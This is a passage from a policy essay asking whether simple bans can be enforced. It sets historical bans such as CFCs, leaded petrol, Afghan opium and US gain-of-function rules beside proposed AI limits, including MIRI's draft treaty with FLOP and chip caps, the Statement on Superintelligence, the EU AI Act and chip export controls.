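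In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that someone was breaking the ban. Annual emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then got 18 Chinese companies to admit that they used the gas to make foam because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and between 2018 and 2019 annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the violations began.

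A capable state with the power to inspect its own factories missed or tolerated an illegal industry for about six years. Outsiders detected it because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where people in other countries can measure it with the right instruments. Even so, the illegal production was small compared with the hundreds of thousands of tonnes the world had once used each year.

Leaded petrol is a better test of the claim that even clumsy governments can enforce simple bans. When the United Nations Environment Programme began campaigning against it in 2002, more than 100 countries still sold it. Almost all of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped by early 2006, Afghanistan and North Korea by 2016, and Algeria, the last, in July 2021. Some of these states could barely collect taxes, but they only had to deal with a few refineries and importers, many of them state-owned, rather than watch motorists.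 A laboratory can also detect lead in a sample from any pump. Drivers had a substitute, since ordinary cars run on unleaded petrol and newer ones need it for their catalytic converters.

Corruption slowed the change but did not prevent it. Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia so that it could keep selling there. Both countries eventually stopped buying the additive. Small piston-engined aircraft, which lacked a ready substitute, kept using leaded fuel.

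The Taliban's ban on opium poppies, announced in April 2022, is the most striking recent case of a poor, badly administered state enforcing a ban on a lucrative product. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that the area under poppies fell from 233,000 hectares that year to 10,800 in 2023, a drop of about 95 per cent. The previous government had also outlawed the crop, with billions of dollars of American help, but never achieved acomparable reduction. Poppy farms are numerous, but a field in flower is visible from the road and by satellite, and the Taliban were willing to destroy crops and ignore the cost to farmers, who lost most of a billion-dollar income. Their success is evidence that a government can enforce a blunt ban without much administrative skill if it has enough force and the offence is easy to see, though few advocates of an AI ban would want to copy the Taliban's methods.

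### Supersonic flight, cloning and edited babies

Since 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land without special permission. Concorde's pilots complied by slowing down before they reached the American coast. Only a few airlines and manufacturers ever had reason to break the rule, and thousands of people on the ground would hear the sonic boom if one did.

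This ban on supersonic flight is very blunt, and it lasted half a century. But it limits speed, while the harm comes from noise, so it also stops aircraft quiet enough to disturb nobody. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound, with special permission, and no audible boom reached the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and write a standard based on noise. The new standard requires more work from officials, who have to decide how much noise to allow and test for it.

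Bans on human reproductive cloning have an even better record. Since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries have outlawed cloning people, and nobody has produced a verified cloned baby. The laws may explain little of this, though, because the United States has no federal statute against it and no verified cloned baby has appeared there either.

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade clinics from implanting edited embryos but set no serious penalty. In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born that year, and a third child followed. According to the court, his team had forged an ethics review. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, broke the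 story after he found documents in a clinical trial registry. In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal code.

Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and some urged him to stop, but none exposed him. That bodes poorly for any scheme that relies on AI companies to report a cheating rival, although a competitor might have more reason to speak up than a friendly academic. The punishment may well have deterred imitators, but it came after the births.

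### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It permits work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the same flask of anthrax may be legal or illegal depending on why a laboratory keeps it, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty's text, yet it expanded its weapons programme at around the time it signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was hidden inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only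 after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet state was able to enforce the ban against its own laboratories but didn't want to. A large number of employees also kept the secret for more than a decade, which is a reason to doubt that big illegal projects will leak.

### Gain-of-function research

In a 2022 LessWrong post on whether a frightening accident would make governments act on AI, Soares recalled telling people early in the pandemic to treat gain-of-function research as a practice run for AI. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban such research after a pandemic that killed millions, it would not manage to ban AI research, which has far more money behind it. Virology ought to be the easier case, because public agencies fund much of it and a government can stop the work by refusing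 to pay, but the United States was still funding gain-of-function research when he wrote.

His point was about adoption, but the American record since 2014 is also the closest available test of whether a state can carry out a simple ban on research.

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The rule could be stated in a sentence and named its viruses, but officials still had to judge what an experiment might do to one. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes one such judgement, using emails from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. In May 2016 the non-profit EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had already built hybrid coronaviruses,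 and it proposed to test how well the viruses infected cells and animals. NIH managers sent the plan to an ad hoc committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function, and the committee let it proceed. The source is a campaign group hostile to such research. NIH has maintained that the work fell outside the rule, and the argument over the pause has now lasted a decade.

Britschgi's *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) reports that in 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a panel in the health department. The panel saw only a handful of proposals, let nearly all go ahead unchanged, and never saw the Wuhan experiments. In 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy that widened the range of studies needing special review, though less than officials had first proposed,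 according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). But the policy still left agencies such as NIH to decide which of their own projects qualified, and the next administration dropped it before it took effect.

#### The 2025 order

In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order cutting funds for "gain-of-function" research. The White House promised that it would "discourage subjective interpretation" of the kind researchers had used to escape oversight, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, and officials had 120 days to write a permanent policy. University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) gives researchers NIH's short definition of the dangerous work: research on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing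 its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". Even some supporters of tighter control thought the order too vague and too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

Two days after the order, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would not consider new awards for dangerous gain-of-function research, and it told existing grant-holders to look for such work in their own laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that no other federal agency had issued instructions by 9 May. In June, NIH said it would also end support for dangerous projects in "countries of concern" and places with weak oversight, and suspend the rest until the permanent policy arrived.

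NIH then had to decide which projects the order covered. In July it suspended 40, and most people who commented on the list disliked it. TAG, a group that campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the suspended grants. It also reported that NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would hamper work on treatments and diagnostics. The list contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long campaigned against gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the officers in charge of virology grants had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses had continued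 even though they met the definition.

OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprinted an NIH statement that gave a different account. According to NIH, staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might qualify, then removed some that they judged did not. The deputy director overruled them and made them submit the whole list. If both accounts are right, the staff used discretion twice, first in choosing which projects to mention and then in shortening the list. Their superiors could correct only the second choice because they could not see the first.

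The permanent policy was due on 2 September 2025 but was delayed. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised NIH on drafts until it let him go that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the arguments inside government were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

#### The 2026 policy

The policy appeared in late July 2026, nearly eleven months late. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called it the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does say "prohibited", in a table on its third page. To find out whether the word applies to an experiment, a scientist has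 to answer two questions:

1. Does the work seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts?
2. Could it "result in significant negative societal consequences"?

The second requires a forecast about public health, farming, the economy or national security. According to a footnote, the reader should also weigh any contribution to medicines or vaccines against those consequences, so two competent virologists could disagree about the same proposal.

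Agencies may fund work that only might lead to one of the outcomes, called "potential" dangerous research, after a review. The lead scientist assesses the proposal first. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution then helps write a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to keep the work out of the forbidden category. A single national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency, or 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. Anyone who unintentionally does forbidden work must halt it and report it within 24 hours.

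The U.S. Government policy on risky pathogen research is a licensing system with a prohibition at its centre. Its text describes it as a move away from lists towards an approach based on risk, roughly the opposite of what the theory of simple rules recommends. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, welcomed that change. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no set of lists could cover everything biologists may come up with, so somebody has to look at the doubtful cases. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who also favours stricter control, is less comfortable with the policy. He says in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

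The prohibition also covers only federal money. Stopping privately funded work would take an act of Congress, though CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that a working group is to consider what to do about private funding. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The prohibition's text gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 180 days in one place and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which falls in mid-November.

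Everything NIH has flagged stays paused until that guidance and the review body exist, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page as of September 2026. Once both exist, the suspension ends and the flagged projects can apply for review. Some stopped research will probably start again when the "explicit prohibition" arrives, so the crude pause, despite its mistakes, was the stricter measure for the projects it caught.

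Soares's pessimism looks partly dated now, since the United States has adopted a ban of sorts six years after the pandemic began. But he was asking for worldwide agreement, and nothing like that has happened. The case is less clear as a test of enforcement. Nobody has found a unit for measuring danger in virology, so every version of the rule has needed experts to interpret it, and the available experts mostly work in the field or fund it. A limit in FLOP would not need that sort of interpretation, at least at first, but it would still face the same trouble with enforcers who disagree with the ban and security agencies that want a way around it.

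### What the successful bans had in common

| Ban | Who had to change | How breaches came to light | What people could use instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States, 1920–33 | Anyone who could brew, distil or smuggle | Raids and informers | Nothing similar | Drinking fell, then recovered much of the way |
| CFCs | A small chemical industry and its customers | Air samples, some taken abroad | Other gases | Near-complete, with one large lapse |
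| Leaded petrol for cars | Refineries and importers | Fuel tests | Unleaded petrol | Sales ended by 2021 |
| Opium poppies, Afghanistan, from 2022 | Large numbers of farmers | Fields in plain view | Less profitable crops | Area fell about 95 per cent in a year |
| Supersonic flight over US land | A few airlines and manufacturers | Noise and radar | Slower flight | Very high compliance |
| Edited babies, China | Clinics with the right skills | A journalist, after the pregnancies began | Other ways to avoid HIV infection | At least three births |
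| Biological weapons | Governments | Defectors and an accident | Other weapons | A vast secret Soviet programme |
| Gain-of-function research, US funding | Federally funded laboratories | Mostly self-reporting | Safer experiments, for some purposes | Disputed |

The visibility of violations explains these results better than the number of producers. Every ban with a good record covers something that an outsider can see, hear or measure without the offender's cooperation. In the bad cases, investigators had to wait for someone to tell them about violations. Having few producers helps, but it is neither necessary nor enough, since the Taliban enforced its ban on a great many farmers and the weapons treaty was broken by a single government.

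How much force a government needs to enforce a ban seems to depend on whether people have a good substitute for what it bans. Motorists hardly noticed the end of leaded petrol, so poor states could manage it with little policing. Drinkers did notice when beer became illegal, and Afghan farmers lost their living when opium poppy was banned. The enforcer's willingness also matters, and making a ban simple doesn't create it. Soviet leaders wanted the banned weapons, and some NIH staff apparently wanted the grants to continue.

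Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but demand for it is closer to demand for alcohol. Under a ban, users could keep today's models but would have no full substitute for the more capable systems they were denied. Governments also want frontier AI for their militaries and intelligence agencies, which was never true of leaded petrol.

### Which bans get passed

Legislators find it easiest to ban things that few people want, so the historical record probably makes bans look easier to enforce than a ban on a popular product would be.

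The bans on supersonic flight and human cloning may have stopped very little, because both activities were rare or absent even where they were legal. Airlines could fly supersonically over the ocean throughout the American ban, but only 14 Concordes ever entered service. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. Cloned babies are also absent from places that have no law against cloning. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear arms, so American compliance with the later treaty banning them is weak evidence that such treaties work.

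State alcohol bans show the same pattern. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* describes a century of temperance campaigning and a wave of state bans passed by referendum before 1920. Many people in the states that voted to go dry presumably already drank little, which may partly explain why Dills and Miron found that those laws had so small an effect.

Looking only at the bans in force today also makes bans seem more successful than they have been, because it leaves out many that people found intolerable and repealed. Americans repealed Prohibition after less than fourteen years, while the supersonic rule stood for fifty-two. Hidden breaches bias the record in the same way. A historian writing in 1978 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet Union's secret weapons program had not yet been exposed.

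The bans on CFCs and leaded petrol are the strongest examples despite these doubts, because both products were widely and profitably used when governments acted, and their use then fell almost to nothing. But industry already had alternatives or could soon develop them. For a ban on something that people want badly and cannot easily replace, the closest precedents are alcohol and opium. The United States reduced drinking only partially and temporarily. The Taliban nearly eliminated opium within a year, but they used means that a democracy could not, and their ban is only four years old.

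## What would a simple AI ban say?

Few people who want an AI ban have drafted one as a law. The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a commentary on its articles. Scher and colleagues admit that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numbers are best guesses.

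The main promise is that no country that signs may build or deploy an artificial superintelligence, or let anyone within its borders do so. That takes only a sentence, but the draft needs many more pages because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce a superintelligence.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download and nobody could recall them, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

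Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only training techniques from an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to agree in writing before the run began. However, Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that developers in this range must report a run but don't need approval, so they may not have settled how strict to be.

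The draft also limits how much computing capacity anyone can keep outside registered facilities that inspectors can enter. The limit is the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI, in one place or on one fast network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few hobbyists.

Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that set numerical limits to avoid disputes over wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships. A FLOP limit below the compute used to train today's largest models would also be stricter than current practice, but it would not require anyone to delete a model.

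### Why the draft counts chips as well as FLOP

An inspector can't see FLOP, because it is a running total of what happens inside the machines. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and their number sets how quickly the total can grow:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues assume that developers use a low-precision number format, in which an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieve half that speed in practice. Sixteen chips would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

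| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (needs permission) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of old models) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A company with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in an afternoon, while someone with the largest cluster allowed outside a registered facility would need two years. A hardware limit can therefore separate small users from large ones without anyone judging what they are trying to build.

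It does less to enforce the lower limits. Sixteen unmonitored chips could break the limit on further training in about ten weeks. Enforcement is also uncertain in the middle of the table, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether the authorities could find a cluster that size.

### Inputs, capabilities and outcomes

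A compute cap is an *input* rule, which limits what goes into a system. A *capability* rule would forbid systems that can do certain things, such as copy themselves onto other computers. An *outcome* rule would forbid whatever leads to a certain result, such as human extinction.

A corporate lawyer argues against laws that define banned AI by its outcome in a 2025 LessWrong post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. A law that forbids AI that causes extinction would apply only after extinction, when nobody is left to enforce it. Legislators could instead forbid AI that *might* cause extinction, but then a court would have to decide how likely that is, which AI researchers have failed to settle.

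Another writer had asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem, given that the law uses them all the time. Courts separate murder from manslaughter, for example, by judging the killer's state of mind. The lawyer answered that society survives when a court gets this wrong, and that the threat of prison deters people from acting anywhere near the legal limit. She expected an AGI ban to look more like product safety law, which mostly relies on fines that a rich company can treat as a business cost. She guessed that multinationals already get perhaps 80 per cent of the gains of tax evasion through legal avoidance, and said an AGI ban that companies avoided to the same extent would be useless.

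She wanted capability rules with precise thresholds, and penalties for crossing them whatever the developer intended. Her examples were an AI's ability to replicate itself, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically. She warned that if the people who worry about AI don't do this work, policymakers will fall back on compute caps, and company lawyers will find ways around them.

Her model is nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These precedents support input rules at least as well as capability rules. Plutonium is an input, and an inspector can weigh it. A missile's range is a capability that engineers can calculate, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how deceptive an AI is. The figures come from inspectors' working rules and export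 guidelines, not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans the spread of nuclear weapons without defining them. So a treaty can ban something without defining it, as long as somebody else supplies the figures.

Capability rules also apply later than input rules. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. If officials wait for test results, a dangerous model may already exist, and they then have to control everyone who might copy or run it. They can check a compute estimate before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so an input rule will stop some harmless large models and may allow a dangerous small one.

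Several readers challenged the lawyer. One said that most of the proposals he knew already used compute or chip counts, such as the limit of eight top-end GPUs in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The lawyer agreed that a chip limit, though people can get around it, is at least workable, unlike a ban on "extinction-risk AI".

Another reader argued that campaigners don't have to talk like legislators, since Americans had campaigned for an "assault weapons" ban under that loose name. The lawyer replied that the law listed particular models and features, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. A third reader thought the list showed the weakness of precise rules. He said many of the listed features just made a gun look military, while some more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. He preferred a list of forbidden AI activities with a catch-all clause for any new route to superintelligence,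 enforced by American and Chinese leaders who were afraid for their own children. The lawyer thought a ban written this way would fail, because a company's lawyers work from the written text. She had also heard from people involved that AI companies had weakened even a voluntary European code.

Another suggestion is to ban far too much at first, then narrow the ban as people learn more. This suits a state with poor judgement better than waiting for an exact definition, because early mistakes would block useful work rather than let a dangerous system through. Officials would still need good judgement to decide what to exempt, and companies would lobby over every decision.

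The MIRI draft is meant to prevent an outcome, but inspectors would check for violations using an input, the FLOP count. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector would have to decide whether a model meets that definition. Under another clause, the parties assume that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Some drug laws similarly presume that a person caught with more than a certain weight is a dealer.

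### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports the project. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, who numbered more than 71,000 by July 2026. The statement does not define superintelligence. An introductory note describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but gives no test for whether a system meets that description. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether scientists agree.

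Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised several objections in a debate with the institute's president, Max Tegmark, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball thinks any statutory definition of superintelligence would cover systems people should want. He imagines an AI that has solved the great open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences, and become better at programming and legal reasoning than any human. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doesn't think it would have to be dangerous, but many definitions would include it. He says that in practice governments would pick a future model, such as GPT-7, and declare it too frightening to build.

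He also sees a problem with lifting the ban. Researchers can't rely on speculation alone to find out whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one under controlled conditions. Governments would license a single group to do that, which would then hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

Tegmark answered that the law is easy to write and needs no definition of superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system will not, for instance, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He compared this with drug regulation. A ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs, as thalidomide did, would not have covered a later drug that damaged their kidneys, but a requirement to test for side effects covers both.

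Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing scheme. He raised the usual objections, that a company can't prove a general-purpose system will never do harm, and that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to hold it back, perhaps by demanding proof that a model won't eliminate jobs. But he said he would accept a specific safety test if someone could devise a credible one. Tegmark, who organised the most prominent call for a prohibition, had within minutes replaced it with an FDA for AI, the kind of agency that a blunt ban is supposed to avoid.

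Others defended the Statement because it is vague. The blogger thezvi, who signed it, reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Scott Alexander saw the Statement as a way for people to show each other that they care before working out specific plans. Tegmark added that people called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are much easier to put into practice.

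Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever", and that he objected to the promise to lift the ban once superintelligence is proven safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed the authors had added that condition to please people like Ball. Ball's preference makes some sense, because a permanent ban would be simpler to administer. Nobody would have to judge when the danger had passed or license a group to find out.

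The vagueness lets people sign the same text with very different laws in mind. thezvi argued that if the critics are right that superintelligence is years away, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development until then. MIRI's researchers present their treaty as one way to carry out such a ban, and it would stop companies from training new frontier models as soon as it came into force.

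### Banning research

A compute cap on its own would not stop AI from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. The MIRI draft therefore forbids some research as well. Its list includes:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods for training across many scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
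- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them

The last two items are fairly blunt. An official can usually tell when a laboratory is designing an AI chip, although ordinary chip research will sometimes overlap with that work. To apply the first item, an official would have to interpret "significantly" and "dramatically" and forecast what a new method might do.

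Suppose a chemist trains a model to suggest drug molecules, which the draft explicitly allows, and finds that her training method would also make chatbots twice as good. A division of the treaty's technical body would have to decide whether her work is restricted and, if so, whether to ban it or only monitor it. This would be much like judging whether a virology experiment might have "significant negative societal consequences" under the American pathogen policy.

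The ban would also restrict speech, because the draft forbids teaching and publishing banned research. Scher and colleagues compare this with American controls on nuclear secrets, which apply even to information that private citizens work out for themselves. It is still unclear whether the US constitution permits those controls. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

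A research ban could achieve much of its purpose without stopping all research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep a paid job. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to progress. If nobody could raise money for a better training method, publish it or sell products based on it, large investors would leave the field, though some enthusiasts might carry on at home.

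This defence is persuasive if progress depends on expensive experiments, but much weaker if a few people can make the next breakthrough with only a whiteboard. He Jiankui went ahead with gene editing even though most of his colleagues would never have done so. But a lone theorist who found a better algorithm would still need chips to use it, so the hardware limit would stop many people who broke the research ban from using what they found. The limit would no longer work if someone found a method that needs only sixteen chips.

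### Who moves the limits?

Any research that evades the ban would weaken the compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, before any ban, the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by about two-thirds each year. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal included a ceiling that would fall for this reason. Ball told Robert Wiblin in an interview that compute thresholds will become outdated, and that governments should regulate companies rather than models.

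Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the FLOP limits, shrink the permitted chip clusters or widen the research ban if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could bring back the looser rules by withholding its consent.

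Setting the cap, like setting an interest rate, is a job for a small group of experts, not a large bureaucracy. But the group would have to know what the best developers could achieve with a given amount of compute, and much of the research that would show this would be illegal. That is one reason for the permitted band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The group could examine the models developers train in that band to see whether methods had improved and whether the cap was still low enough.

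Legislators could write a timetable for lowering the compute cap into the treaty, so that nobody would have to decide on each reduction. A cap that fell by two-thirds every year would go from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. But if the research ban worked, the falling cap would outlaw more and more harmless training, and if someone made a sudden breakthrough, the cap would fall too slowly.

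### How blunt could the ban be?

Much of the discretion in the MIRI draft is meant to preserve things people value. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology, safety tests and anything else its head considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running today's chatbots in registered data centres, so inspectors would have to tell whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one.

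A shorter treaty could forbid every training run above 10²² FLOP and every cluster above 16 H100s, with no exceptions. Inspectors would need little expertise to enforce it. It would also shut down the data centres behind every major AI service and, because the draft's chip limit covers every supercomputer, the supercomputers used for weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues considered other blunt measures, such as stopping all production of AI chips or destroying the existing ones. A country that then broke the treaty would need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss.

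The proposed treaty sets three limits that officials can apply mostly by counting: a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for training new models, 10²³ FLOP for further training of old ones, and 16 H100s outside registered facilities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty is a licensing scheme. Officials could run it badly without much danger, because a model they wrongly approved would probably be weaker than models people already use. Mistakes would be far more dangerous in decisions about exemptions above the cap, forbidden research, and the level of the cap itself. An official who exempted the wrong project, or failed to lower the cap in time, could allow someone to build the system that the treaty is meant to prevent.

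## How have detailed and blunt AI rules fared so far?

No government has capped training compute, so nobody has tested a ban like the one MIRI drafted. But governments have made narrower AI rules, both detailed and blunt. The blunt ones have tended to take effect sooner, but they have mostly covered things that few companies were doing, and the one order that took a leading company's newest product off the market lasted 18 days.

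### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and contains both blunt and detailed rules. Article 5 bans certain uses outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it), software that reads the emotions of employees or pupils, and face-recognition databases built by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Other articles allow "high-risk" systems under certain conditions. For instance, a company that sells software for screening job applicants must manage the software's risks, check its training data, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it.

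The EU AI Act's prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, as planned. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and industry had lobbied for more time. The same amendment added a ban on AI-made intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026. This contrast is some evidence that prohibitions are easier to adopt and bring into force than detailed rules.

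The EU AI Act's prohibitions don't yet show that blunt bans are easier to enforce than detailed rules. Regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million, or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, for breaking the prohibitions since August 2025. There seems to be no public case of anyone paying such a fine, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities who would impose it. Companies may be obeying, since few of them engaged in the banned practices to begin with. But violations could also be going unnoticed, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an employer's software is reading its workers' emotions.

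An obvious target of the ban on scraping faces is Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total under the EU's older data-protection law. Clearview has no European office, denies that the law covers it, and appears to have paid little or none of the money. The regulators found and understood the violation but couldn't make a company based abroad comply, and a simpler rule would not have helped them.

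The prohibitions are also less blunt than they look. The European Commission's guidelines explaining them run to about 140 pages. Police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child, and the ban on manipulative AI applies only where the manipulation causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm". The European Parliament's version of the ban on intimate imagery exempted systems with effective safeguards against making such images, so someone would have to judge which safeguards are effective.

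The Act also has a compute threshold. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but it may train a model of any size and can contest the classification. This is close to what the sceptic in the 2022 LessWrong discussion wanted, a measurable threshold above which developers must deal with a government office. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice that explains these duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

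### Chip export controls

American controls on selling AI chips to China began with two numbers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, required a licence for any chip that reached both. One was a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The other measure was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters in large training runs. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Its link speed of 600 gigabytes per second was exactly the limit.

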